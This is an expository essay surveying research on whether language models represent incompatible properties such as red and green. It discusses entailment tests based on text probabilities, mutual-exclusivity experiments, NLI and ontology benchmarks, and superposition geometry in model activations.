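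Suppose a speaker has said "It is red" about a tile. If the tile is round, the speaker can then repeat "It is red" (weight 1), say "It is not green" (1), say "It is round" (4) or stop (1), for a total weight of 7. If the tile is square, "It is square" replaces "It is round" and has the same weight. In both cases, the speaker stops with probability 1/7. Half of red tiles are round, so the probability of "It is round" is half of 4/7, or 2/7.

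| Next sentence | Probability after "It is red" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "It is not green" | 1/7 | 0 |
| "It is round" | 2/7 | 0.69 |
| "It is green" | 0 | minus infinity |

In this example, repeating a sentence is always as likely as stopping, so the last two terms of the formula cancel. The score of zero correctly indicates that "red" entails "not green". In the other direction, "It is red" after "It is not green" scores 0.69, because half the tiles that aren't green are blue. The probabilities therefore also show that red and green are contraries, not contradictories.

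However, a score of zero does not guarantee entailment. If listeners still expected half of all red tiles to be round but only a quarter were, "It is round" would have probability 1/7, the same as stopping, and would score zero. Merrill and colleagues report a published correction to the 2022 work on this point, because the test can misclassify rare pairs of nearly contradictory sentences as entailment. With contraries, a sentence that is almost never true after another can therefore look like one that always is, so it is safer to test "not green" after "red" than "green" after "red".

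### The test on real models

Nobody could apply the formula by counting sentences alone, even in a large collection of text, because most sentences never recur. An estimate published with the theorem says that counting would require about ten billion sentences to cover four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as much. A trained model can assign probabilities to sentences it has never seen, but those probabilities may be wrong. The formula also depends on how likely a sentence is to follow itself, and training does little to make a model estimate that probability well.

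Merrill and colleagues tried the test on the smallest and largest public versions of six families of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They took sentence pairs from four large collections in which people had judged whether one sentence entails the other. The scores separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance but far from perfectly, and the separation was generally better in models that predicted text better. In Pythia, a model whose developers published snapshots throughout its training, performance on three of the collections rose sharply at around a billion words and word fragments of training.

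In all four collections, however, entailed sentences had higher scores than non-entailed ones, the opposite of what was predicted. If speakers avoid redundancy, an entailed sentence should be a less likely continuation than one that adds information, and so should have a lower score. The predicted direction worked better only for some constructions, such as "I saw James" followed by "I saw James or Olivia", which hardly anyone would write.

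The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theorem allows. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and looked for cases in which the first five entailed the sixth. After checking by hand, they found that the rate ranged from 0.24 percent in Wikipedia to 1.88 percent in a collection of news articles. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 22,000. Most of the confirmed cases were repetitions, summaries or conclusions. The researchers suggest that people write down a conclusion after explaining it because the explanation has made it easy to take in. They acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also have reversed the scores.

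The experiment is good evidence that a model's probabilities reflect some relations between meanings, but only indirect evidence about exclusion. The researchers grouped contradictory pairs with merely unrelated ones, since neither involves entailment, and the results were similar when they left the contradictory pairs out. None of their specially built test sets paired a property with the denial of its contrary, as in "It is red" and "It is not green". Because the direction of the test varied between constructions, we can't predict how such pairs would score.

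### Where an ideal model would fail

Even if speakers met every assumption of the theorem, it might not distinguish properties that exclude each other from properties that never occur together. In the tile example, suppose "red" becomes "solid gold", "green" becomes "a mile wide", and "blue" becomes "neither", and the objects are spheres that are polished or dull instead of tiles that are round or square. No sphere happens to be both solid gold and a mile wide, just as no tile was both red and green. Every sentence is true in as many situations as before, so every probability is the same, and "It is solid gold" followed by "It is not a mile wide" still scores exactly zero.

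The same happens in general, because the probability of a text is an average over situations, weighted by how often speakers have each one in mind. A situation that no speaker has in mind contributes nothing, whether it is impossible or merely never arises. So "entailment" in the theorem means "true in every situation that speakers describe". In this sense, being gold entails not being a mile wide, and an ideal model would have no way to distinguish this accidental entailment from a necessary one.

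This supports the sceptic only if the two combinations are alike for speakers in every way. But real speakers also describe situations they know are imaginary, and they choose their words according to what a listener might think possible. Under a more general theorem from the 2022 work, an ideal model's probabilities determine a relation between meanings if, whenever two languages differ in that relation, some text is more probable in one than in the other. The sceptic therefore has to claim that no such text exists for exclusion, which seems unlikely to be true.

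### Corrections, inferences and statements of impossibility

Texts sometimes discuss impossibility directly. Philosophers write that nothing can be red and green all over, and "round square" is a stock example of an impossible object. But philosophers who write about the mile-wide gold sphere usually say that it could exist. A model that learned to predict both kinds of writing would have to treat impossible combinations differently from possible ones that don't occur.

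A model could learn to reproduce "Nothing can be red and green all over" without drawing any conclusion about a particular ball. Explicit statements also cover very few cases. A hundred colour words make 4,950 pairs, and probably no one has written that nothing can be both teal and maroon. People also use "can't be both" loosely. "You can't be both a banker and a poet" is false, since T. S. Eliot was both, but it has the same form as the true sentence about colours.

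Corrections are much more common than statements about impossibility. Someone who says "The door isn't red, it's green" replaces one colour with the other, as we would expect if a door could be only one colour. But people also correct each other about things that are compatible. Merrill and colleagues quote a restaurant review in which a customer complains that a beer contained a lemon, and adds "Not an orange- a lemon." No slice of fruit is both, but a glass could contain a slice of each. A model that took every correction as a sign of exclusion would wrongly treat some compatible properties as incompatible.

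An inference from one property to the absence of another is better evidence. "The getaway car was red, so it wasn't Anna's green one" makes sense only if a red car can't also be green. Texts also contain inferences by elimination, which are easy to confuse with these. In a Wikipedia passage quoted by Merrill and colleagues, the writer argues that the extinct animal *Glaucosaurus* was not of one kind and concludes that it was very likely of another. That step assumes the animal was at least one of the two, but contraries such as red and green only guarantee that a thing can't be both.

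Even "The car was red, so it wasn't the green one" does not fully separate the two hypotheses, since people reason in the same way from mere regularities. For example, "It's solid gold, so it isn't a mile wide" is a good inference about any real sphere. The difference appears when writers describe imagined situations, since a coherent story can contain a mile-wide gold sphere but not a wall that is red and green all over. Stories, plans and remarks about what would have happened otherwise are therefore the texts most likely to distinguish what is impossible from what has merely never happened.

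The sceptic's conclusion is too strong, because some texts are evidence that two properties are incompatible. The sceptic can still claim that such texts are rare and cover only a few well-known pairs. To learn that teal and maroon exclude each other, a model has to generalise from those pairs, and how it generalises depends on more than the text it was trained on.

### One name per object and one colour per surface

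Every learner favours some generalisations over others before seeing the evidence. A bias towards "each surface has one colour" would let a model extend the exclusion between red and green to every other pair of colours. Nobody seems to have tested this bias by training models, but many studies have examined a similar one in children.

When an experimenter shows children a ball and an unfamiliar kitchen tool and asks for "the dax", most hand over the tool, apparently because the ball already has a name. Psychologists call this tendency mutual exclusivity, and it appears at around 15 to 17 months. It might be a bias in how children learn words, or children might be reasoning that a speaker who wanted the ball would have said "ball".

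Despite its name, mutual exclusivity is a rule about how many names an object has, not how many colours a surface has. A child who insisted on one name per object would resist calling a dog a pet and an animal as well, although it can be all three. "Sofa" and "couch" also break the rule, although they name the same kind of thing. And someone could follow the rule for every object and still think that the one called "ball" is red and green all over.

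Experiments on mutual exclusivity are still useful because they show what it takes for a neural network to acquire a bias of this general form. In *Deep daxes*, Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020) trained networks to match words with objects by placing both in one space, with each word close to its object. They varied what competed during training. When objects competed, training moved "book" towards a book and away from randomly chosen other objects. When words competed, training moved the book towards "book" and away from other words. Some networks had both kinds of competition.

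At test, the network matched a new word either to the closest object or to the object for which the word was the most likely name compared with all other words. The second method imitates the child's reasoning about the speaker. One set of tests used symbols for objects and was based on 620 transcribed utterances by parents. The other used about 30,000 captioned photographs, with dogs as the unfamiliar objects because the researchers had kept every matched example of a dog out of training. The table gives the percentage of new words that the networks matched to the new object.

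| What competed in training | Symbols, closest object | Symbols, most likely name | Photographs, closest object | Photographs, most likely name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects | 37 | 80 | 44 | 59 |
| words | 67 | 78 | 54 | 54 |
| both | 87 | 90 | 80 | 79 |
| *random choice* | 33 | 33 | 45 | 45 |

When only objects competed and the network picked the closest one, it performed at chance or slightly above. It showed exclusivity only when words competed for objects, either during training or when it made its choice. This suggests that learning which words go with which things isn't enough to produce a bias toward exclusivity, and that something also has to make the alternatives compete.

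Softmax makes the probabilities of a language model's possible next words sum to one, so raising the probability of "red" after "The ball is" lowers that of "green". But it also lowers the probabilities of "round" and "heavy", and a red ball can be both. This tradeoff between words is therefore a poor guide to which properties exclude each other.

Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, looked for mutual exclusivity in models trained only on text. He trained 45 small models on about four million words that American adults had spoken to children, using five random starting points for each combination of three model sizes (2.9 to 33.5 million parameters) and three training lengths. The main test used texts such as "there is a cup and a book. this is a", with or without "that is a cup" inserted before the last sentence. If the cup has already been named, the remaining object should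 be the book, so the inserted sentence should make "cup" less likely at the end.

In every combination of model size and training, naming an object, such as a cup, raised the probability of the same name in 85 to 100 percent of cases. The average increase ranged from a factor of about 1.8 to about 4.4. The effect was weaker in models that predicted text better, but it never reversed. The models had learned to repeat words, which is unsurprising given how adults talk to small children ("That's a ball. See the ball?"). When an adult mentioned one of the nine nouns that Cacioli studied, the same noun recurred within three sentences 36 percent of the time on average. Only 524 of the 893,989 sentences contained two or more of the nouns, and most of those were compounds such as "kitty cat".

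Cacioli also tried made-up names. The models sometimes seemed to prefer a new name for a new object, but this preference was strongest when he removed the familiar object from the text, which left nothing to exclude. He concluded that the models were responding to similarities between their internal representations of the made-up words.

This is fair evidence that a small amount of speech to children doesn't teach a text-only model to reason by elimination about two objects. It is much weaker evidence about large models. The biggest Llama 2 model that Merrill and colleagues tested is about 2,000 times the size of Cacioli's biggest, and its training text was far larger and contained many more contrasts. Cacioli leaves open whether much larger models would behave differently.

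Neither study tested whether models favour one colour per surface. Models might, because a single rule for all colours is much simpler to store than 4,950 separate facts about pairs. But "nothing is ever two colours" is as simple as "nothing can be two colours", so a preference for simplicity could extend the pattern to teal and maroon without settling which rule the model has learned. Training models on invented words could address that question more directly.

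### Following a norm and reproducing its traces

Some philosophers think that a model's behaviour, however correct, would not show that it treats red and green as incompatible. On Brandom's account, whether two claims are incompatible depends on what speakers are entitled to say, and so on norms. A text records what people did while following those norms. A model trained on it might come to follow the norms too, or might only reproduce the patterns they left in the text.

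Brandom's account belongs to a wider view called inferentialism. As *Elenchus* (2026) summarises it, the meaning of a sentence is its role in inference: what it follows from, what follows from it, and what it is incompatible with. Many of these inferences are good because of what the words mean rather than their logical form. An example would be "It is red all over, so it is not green". If this view is right, a model is more likely to learn from text that two properties exclude each other than it first seemed, because text contains many of the inferences people draw.

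Arai and Tsugawa argue that inferentialism describes language models better than its rivals do. It explains meaning without appealing to a link between words and things outside language, a link that models trained on text lack, and it doesn't require deciding whether models have minds. They argue that norms enter through RLHF, where human judgments of better and worse answers shape what the model produces. They also accept that Brandom's theory is in serious tension with how these models process language.

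The philosopher Reto Gubelmann has also argued that models take part in some norm-governed practices through such training. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects this on the grounds that taking part in a practice requires experience, intentions and accountability. On that view, models are tools that people use within their practices. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further. He argues that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you and hold you to what you said, and that no evidence about behaviour could establish that a system has that position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a system that position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the outputs even have literal meanings, because they think literal meaning requires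 intentions that models don't have.

Fenoglio may well be right about commitment. Nobody can hold a model responsible for calling a wall red as they could a decorator. But whatever we decide about a model's standing among speakers, we can still ask whether it infers "not green" from "red" for a new object or within a supposition. A chess program is not answerable to its opponent for keeping to the rules either, yet we can ask whether it works out which squares are under attack or has memorised many games. The two kinds of program would play differently in a position that nobody had reached before.

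Philosophers also disagree about how much an inference requires. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) contrasts two accounts. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers one belief from others must take those others to support it. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think this is true only of a richer kind of inference, and that the basic kind is a transition between mental states that need not be conscious or reflective. If they are right, a thinker could infer "not green" from "red" without any view about why one supports the other. Anyone who claims that language models make such inferences would still have to show that the models' internal states count as mental.

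In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which would explain why better models have not ended them. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that produces "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything. Two philosophers could disagree about this and still agree on whether the model will call a wall green after being told that it is red all over.

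## Whether models' answers respect exclusion

The most direct evidence of whether a model treats red and green as incompatible is what it writes and the probabilities it gives to words it might have written. Both are easy to collect, but the probabilities are especially easy to misread.

### One slot for the next word

Suppose a text stops after "The ball is", and the only candidates for the next word are "red", "green" and "round". If their scores are equal, each has a probability of about 0.33. Now suppose an earlier mention of red paint adds 2 to the score of "red". Since e² is about 7.39, the softmax function gives "red" a probability of 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79, and each of the other two words 1/9.39, or about 0.11.

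| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.79 |
| green | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 |
| round | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 |

"Green" has lost two thirds of its probability, although its own score hasn't changed. "Round" has fallen just as far, and a ball can be both red and round. The words compete for probability because only one of them can come next, whatever they mean. So the drop for "green" doesn't by itself show that the model takes red to rule out green.

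The ratio of "green" to "round" is more informative, because competition with "red" can't change it. In the table, this ratio is 1 to 1 both before and after. If "green" became fifty times less likely than "round" after "The ball is red all over. It is also", the model would have lowered the score of "green" in particular.

A simpler remedy is to ask the model "Is the ball red?", "Is the ball green?" and "Is the ball round?" in three separate runs. In each run, "yes" competes with "no" instead of one property competing with another, so the softmax function allows "yes" to have a probability of 0.9 all three times. If the text has already described the ball as red, and "yes" gets 0.02 for green but 0.97 for round, competition between the property words can't explain the difference.

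### Correcting for the competition

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, kept the unfinished sentences but corrected for the number of words in competition. A probability of 0.02 is low if there are only two sensible ways to continue, but about average if there are fifty. They therefore estimated how many plausible next words there were and used that number, N, to convert a word's probability p into the probability v that the word is a valid continuation:

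v = Np / (1 − p + Np)

To find N, they took the most likely words that together make up, say, 95 percent of the probability, and raised e to the power of their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. N is 50 if fifty words are equally likely, and smaller if a few of them dominate. When N is 50, a word with probability 0.02 gets a v of about 0.5, a word with probability 0.1 gets 0.85, and a word with probability 0.001 gets 0.05.

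The researchers then scored pairs of sentences that differ only in the last word. Some pairs put a thing into two categories, such as "A Golden Retriever is a mammal" and "A Golden Retriever is a reptile". Others put a place into two locations, such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France". If the two last words have validity v and w, the probability that exactly one of them is valid is

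v(1 − w) + w(1 − v).

A model passes an item if this is more than 0.5, its value when each word has an even chance of being valid. Algebra shows that this requires one word's probability of being valid to be above 0.5 and the other's to be below it.

Richardson and colleagues tested twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The models passed 49 to 68 percent of the category items but only 9 to 32 percent of the location items. Faulty items can't explain failure rates this high, since two annotators who checked a sample accepted 88 and 92 percent of the location items that had survived filtering.

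### "Exactly one" and "not both"

The researchers tested whether exactly one of two statements holds, which is the condition for contradictories. Contraries only have to meet the weaker condition that they don't both hold, which has probability 1 − vw. For example, Paris can't be in both Germany and Spain, but it is in neither. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that small models fail to respect exclusion.

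| Validity of the two words | Exactly one | Not both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.9525 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.9975 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

The "exactly one" score can't distinguish a model that lacks information from one that violates exclusion. A model with no information about a village might give each of two candidate countries a probability of 0.05, which is consistent with exclusion. A model that confidently places the village in both countries, giving each 0.95, violates exclusion. Both fail the "exactly one" condition with the same score, 0.095.

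Many of the location failures were of the harmless kind, as we can infer from a second set of results. Richardson and colleagues repeated the test with N set to the plain number of words in the likely group. This number is never smaller than the original N, so the change can only raise a word's validity, and an item can go from failing to passing only if neither word was above 0.5 before. Pass rates on the location items rose by 30 to 39 percentage points for every model, to between 43 and 69 percent. So at least 30 percent of the location items had at first failed because neither place was above 0.5. A low value need not mean ignorance, since "Paris is in" might naturally continue with "the north of France".

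The test is also too easy for some models to pass, because both words still compete in one softmax. In an example the researchers used for a different test, "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", both "flea" and "insect" are correct. The largest Gemma model gave "flea" a validity of 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. The "exactly one" formula turns these into a score of 0.81, so the model would pass a test of whether fleas and insects exclude each other, although every flea is an insect. Larger models tended to favour the more specific word, and in the Gemma family the pass rate for inferences such as "It is a dog, so it is a mammal" fell from 80 percent in the smallest model to 45 percent in the largest. A fair test of exclusion would need compatible pairs, such as "flea" and "insect", as a control.

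"Exactly one" is the right condition for contradictories, but the models did badly on these too, passing only 16 to 23 percent of items that paired a sentence such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog" with its negation. The two sentences begin differently, so their last words don't compete directly. But people seldom write what a thing is not, so the words that usually follow "is not a" may be a poor guide to what a model takes to be false.

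Replacing "exactly one" with "not both" would make the test too easy, since a model that assigned a low probability to every continuation would score almost perfectly. A better test supplies one of the two facts. If the text says that the ball is red all over, the model has been given its colour, and we can check whether it infers that the ball isn't green.

### Sentences that differ by one word

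Researchers in natural language inference have long used tests of this form. A system reads one sentence and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) replaced a single word in captions from a training collection, changing "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar", for example. They tested three neural networks that predate today's language models. The networks classified 52 to 66 percent of the 8,193 pairs correctly, and 85 to 96 percent of the 699 pairs that differed in colour, such as red and blue.

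The good result on colours seems to come from training on particular pairs of words. For one of the three networks, the researchers counted how often the training examples presented the same two words as a contradiction.

| Contradictions with the same two words in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

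A network that had learned the general rule that two values of one determinable exclude each other would need no practice with a particular pair. This one seems to have learned largely pair by pair, at least in part, which is what one would expect from a separate rule for each pair of colours. (Rare pairs also tend to contain rare words, so the network may sometimes have failed because it hardly knew the words. The three networks got only 3 to 32 percent right on planets.)

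A high score on the colour pairs is weaker evidence than it seems. In the whole test, 87 percent of the pairs were contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system that Glockner and colleagues tried. They acknowledged the imbalance and recommended the test only as a supplement to others. They also used "contradiction" loosely. A man can hold a saxophone and a guitar at once, but they counted a sentence saying he holds one as contradicting a sentence saying he holds the other. They told the people who labelled the pairs to treat both sentences as describing the same event, and they assumed that the first sentence mentions whatever is most prominent in that event.

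Compatible descriptions provide the missing control, because a system that answered "contradiction" whenever two descriptions differed would get them wrong. Lai and colleagues analysed a sample of 100 items, 18 of which depended on recognising that two descriptions can both be true, such as onlookers watching and a girl batting in a softball game.

Word order is another useful control. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, used sentences like "The woman is more cheerful than the man". This contradicts "The woman is less cheerful than the man" but entails "The man is less cheerful than the woman", which has the same words in a different order. A system that only noticed "more" in one sentence and "less" in the other would give both pairs the same label and get one wrong. They concluded that the network they studied relied on shortcuts instead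 of general rules, although it could learn some abstract rules from better training examples. The same control would work for colours, since "The red ball is beside the green box" mentions two contraries without ascribing them to one thing.

Negated adjectives can be used to test whether a system distinguishes contraries from contradictories. Strictly, "He is not tall" doesn't entail "He is short", since he may be of average height, but listeners often take it that way. They are less likely to infer "He is tall" from "He is not short". Hénot-Mortier, in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (2024), compared the two inferences in 107 pairs of adjectives, using sentences such as "He is not tall. She too is short." The probabilities that three of four older models, including GPT-2, gave to such sentences showed an asymmetry similar to people's. But differences in word frequency may explain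 part of this asymmetry, and the models didn't treat negation as reversing meaning. Hénot-Mortier therefore doubted that they had an abstract representation of antonymy.

### "Can an A be a B?"

One can also ask a chatbot directly whether two descriptions are compatible. Crum, De Santis and colleagues (2024) did this in *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* to improve ontologies, which are formal catalogues of classes and how they relate. Two classes are disjoint if nothing can belong to both, like fish and mammals. The researchers pointed out that "woman" and "US president" are not disjoint, because a woman could hold the office even though none has. That makes the pair like "gold" and "a mile wide" rather than "red" and "green".

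Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters were tested on 1,148 pairs of classes, 370 of them disjoint, with the question worded in two ways.

| Model | "Is the class A disjoint from B?" | "Can a A be a B?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 42% correct | 79% correct |
| Llama 3 | 37% | 80% |
| Mistral 0.3 | 33% | 74% |
| Qwen 2 | 66% | 74% |

When the question used the technical term "disjoint", Mistral answered "yes" to almost every pair and Qwen answered "no" to almost every pair, so their scores were close to the 32 and 68 percent that constant answers would get. Both models did much better when the researchers asked the question in ordinary language. Their poor scores may therefore reflect trouble with the word "disjoint" rather than with exclusion.

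Even the better scores don't show that the models distinguish "cannot be both" from "never is both". The researchers labelled a pair "not disjoint" only if the two classes shared a subclass or an actual member in the ontology. The test therefore has no compatible pairs like "woman" and "US president", which could overlap but haven't. A model that represented only which classes have members in common could get a perfect score. When the researchers ran Gemma 2 on the whole ontology, it classified mosques and museums as disjoint, and they cite Hagia Sophia in Istanbul as a counterexample.

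Another check doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If one property excludes a second, the second also excludes the first, so a model's answer shouldn't depend on their order. With the ordinary question, the four models scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on a measure of this symmetry, where 1 is perfect. *Math Natural Language Inference* found a similar problem with mathematical sentences. When models judged that one sentence contradicted another, they failed to give the same verdict with the order reversed in about one case in ten.

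*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that human annotators of an earlier collection were even less consistent, so an occasional asymmetry doesn't show that someone has no grasp of contradiction.

*Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes a test of larger models on a related task. Twelve models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1, read the names of the classes in an ontology and list the disjoint pairs. The test scores their answers against the pairs that the ontology's designers recorded as disjoint, and designers usually leave out the obvious ones. The music ontology in the test has 60 classes, which make 1,770 pairs, but its designers recorded only two as disjoint. A model that correctly listed a hundred others would lose marks for each one, so a low score is poor evidence that a model fails to recognise exclusion.

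### Stripes and mixed groups

A model that respects exclusion must also avoid applying it to a whole whose parts differ in colour, such as a striped flag or a box of blocks in two colours. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) includes simple questions of this kind as a preliminary check. If 20 blocks are on a table and 20 of them are red, the answer to "Are all of them blue?" is "no", but only because red excludes blue. If 12 are red and 8 are blue, the group has both colours, and the answer to "Are all of the blocks red?" is "no" because only 12 of the 20 are red.

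A model could correctly answer the question about 20 red blocks by saying "no" whenever the text doesn't mention the property. Asking whether all the blocks are wooden would reveal this shortcut, since red blocks may or may not be wooden.

Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) studied mixed groups in more detail in *Neither True nor False*. They wrote 100 scenarios. In one, someone draws five hearts on a card, three red and two not. They then had seven open models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, classify sentences about the hearts as true, false or neither. Linguists generally hold that "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" are each neither true nor false of such a card.

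| Sentence about the mixed group | Expected answer | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the hearts were red | false | correct at least 96% of the time |
| Not all the hearts were red | true | correct at least 99% of the time |
| The hearts were red | neither | "neither" 40% of the time |
| The hearts weren't red | neither | "neither" 8% of the time, "false" 84% |

On average, the models answered "neither" to both of the last two sentences in only 5 percent of scenarios. Nakshbandi and colleagues count this as a failure, but it is less of a failure with respect to exclusion. Four of the seven models most often called both sentences false, and contraries can both be false, though they can't both be true. "All red" and "none red", said of the hearts, are contraries in this sense. The models' answers therefore fit an understanding that a mixed group is neither all red nor entirely without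 red.

This result doesn't directly apply to a striped flag, because the scenario states how many hearts are red, while someone who reads "a red and green flag" has to infer that the colours belong to different parts. The scenario also describes the remaining hearts as "not red" instead of naming a contrary colour, so the models didn't need to know that green excludes red. These models, like those that Richardson and colleagues tested, are small by the standards of 2026, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the most capable models.

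Long answers test models differently, because a model has to keep its own claims compatible. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives criteria for finding contradictions in the answers of models that handle both images and text. An answer contradicts itself if it makes two claims about the same object that can't both be true under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same way of measuring, and withdraws neither. In one example, a model solving a sliding-block puzzle calls a block horizontal and later tells the user to move the same block, now described as vertical. The criteria include the qualifications that colour sentences need, so calling one stripe red and another green would not count as a contradiction. A model could make the block mistake even if it always answered "no" to "Can a block be horizontal and vertical at once?"

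### Different routes to the same answers

Each shortcut produces some correct answers, so a researcher needs questions on which the shortcuts fail. The table compares the correct answers to five questions with the answers that two simple rules give. One rule is to answer "no" when asked about any colour other than the first one the text mentions, and the other is to answer "no" when asked about any property the text doesn't attribute to the thing.

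| Text | Question | Correct answer | "No" to a second colour | "No" to anything not ascribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is red all over. | Is it green? | no | no | no |
| The ball is red all over. | Is it made of rubber? | unknown | unknown | no |
| The flag has red and green stripes. | Is part of it green? | yes | no | yes |
| The ball was red until Ann painted it green. | Is its surface green now? | yes | no | yes |
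| The ball is not green. | Is it red? | unknown | no | no |

Only the question about the green ball tests exclusion directly, and both rules give the right answer to it. A model that answered all five questions correctly would not be following either rule. If it did equally well with teal and maroon, it would probably not be relying on practice with familiar pairs either.

But a model that answers all five questions correctly might still have learned only how people use the words. Speakers call striped flags red and green and describe things that change colour, but they hardly ever call one patch both colours at once. A model could answer correctly by tracking this usage, including which part and time the words describe. The qualifications in the questions therefore rule out the possibility that the model has learned only that the words are not used together, but not that it has learned in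 detail when speakers do and don't combine them.

Asking the model to explain itself would not settle the question, because a model can be given a rule and fail to apply it. When Nakshbandi and colleagues added the rule about mixed groups to their instructions, one model, Yi-1.5, recognised the gap for both sentences in 56 percent of scenarios, up from 1 percent. Llama 3.1 got worse, calling both sentences false in 99 percent of scenarios, up from 54 percent. So a model that writes "a surface can have only one colour at a time" may or may not use that principle when it answers a question about a particular ball.

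Correct answers also don't show how a model stores the exclusion. Suppose one model has a separate rule for each pair of familiar colours and another has a single slot for colour. They would answer every question about those colours the same way, but their activations could differ even for red and green.

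## What the arrangement of concepts in a model's space can show

Researchers often describe the layout of a model's activations by the angles between directions. If two directions are written as vectors of length one, multiplying their matching entries and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

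Every arrangement of these directions that researchers have found has several possible causes, and most of these have nothing to do with which properties one surface can have at the same time. So even if the directions for red and green were opposite, the model might not represent the colours as opposed, and if they were at right angles, it might not represent them as unrelated.

### Two features on one line

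The standard explanation of opposite directions comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter one and then recover the original. Each number stood for the strength of an artificial feature, and most were usually zero. The shorter list had fewer dimensions than there were features, so the network could keep them all only by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The last step of the recovery was a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

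Suppose such a network has to store two features, red and green, in a single number h, and each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). It can set h = red − green, then recover red as ReLU(h) and green as ReLU(−h).

| Red | Green | h | Red as recovered | Green as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code works in three cases out of four. When both features are present they cancel, and the network recovers neither.

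That loss matters little if the fourth case, where both features are present, is rare. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A network that stored only red would have to guess the value of green, and its best guess, p, has an average squared error of p(1 − p). The code with opposite signs is wrong only when both features are present, and then by 1 on each, so its average squared error is 2p². With p at 0.1, the errors are 0.09 and 0.02. The code with opposite signs has the lower error whenever p is below one third, and its error is zero if the two features never occur together.

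Training reduces error, so it tends to put features that rarely occur together in opposite directions along one line. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by training networks to represent four features in two dimensions. The features came in two pairs, and only one member of a pair could be present at a time. The networks gave each pair its own line, with the two members in opposite directions. They put features that always occurred together at right angles, or side by side when there were too few dimensions for that.

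However, the calculation with p at 0.1 assumed that red and green were independent. Two features can share a line simply because both are rare, so "solid gold" and "a mile wide" could share one as easily as "red" and "green". In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five independent features and two dimensions. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the four most important ones formed two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, all five formed a pentagon. So if two concepts point in opposite directions, we can't conclude that they occur together less often than chance, let alone that they exclude each other.

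These were also very small networks with invented data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. (Whether the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models show the same opposition is a separate matter.)

### Failing to encode a combination and encoding it as impossible

Suppose a language model stored red and green only as a single number, h = red − green. "The wall is red all over and green all over" would then give h = 0, and so would "The wall is neither red nor green". Only the second sentence can be true, for example of a blue wall. But later layers would receive the same number in both cases, so the model couldn't classify the first sentence as impossible and the second as possible. To do so, it would need to represent the combination of red and green differently from the absence of both.

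If a model represents red and green at right angles, each with its own dimension, a later layer can compute ReLU(red + green − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases. The model could use that number to answer "no" when someone asks whether the description is possible. It could also use it to answer "unlikely", so the number alone would not show whether the model represents red and green as incompatible or only as unlikely to occur together. Still, right angles let a model represent the incompatibility, even though they seem to suggest that the two colors are unrelated. Opposite directions don't, although they look more like a representation of contraries.

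A thermometer has the same limitation. It can't show 15 and 16 degrees at once, because its column has only one height. An engineer could learn from the design that one place has one temperature, but nothing in the thermometer distinguishes a pair of readings that is impossible from one that just never occurs. In 1929 Wittgenstein imagined a perfect notation whose rules would forbid writing "red and blue" of one place. Someone who could write only in that notation could neither say nor deny that a place was both.

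A single slot is a good account of how a model keeps track of a ball that Ann paints green, because writing "green" into the ball's record erases "red". A defender of the single slot could reply that exclusion is just this inability to hold both colours. But language models have to hold both colours somewhere to process two witnesses' conflicting accounts of a car, which they should not accept together, or the sentence "Nothing is red and green all over".

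Each word position in a language model has its own activation, so a model could represent "red" at one position and "green" at another, and still have a single slot for the colour it takes a car to have. A researcher who found h = red − green at one layer and position would need to check the others before concluding that the model can't represent red and green together.

### One corner for each value

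Opposite directions are also limited because each direction has only one opposite. Red excludes green, brown and turquoise equally strictly, but those three can't all lie opposite red unless they share one direction.

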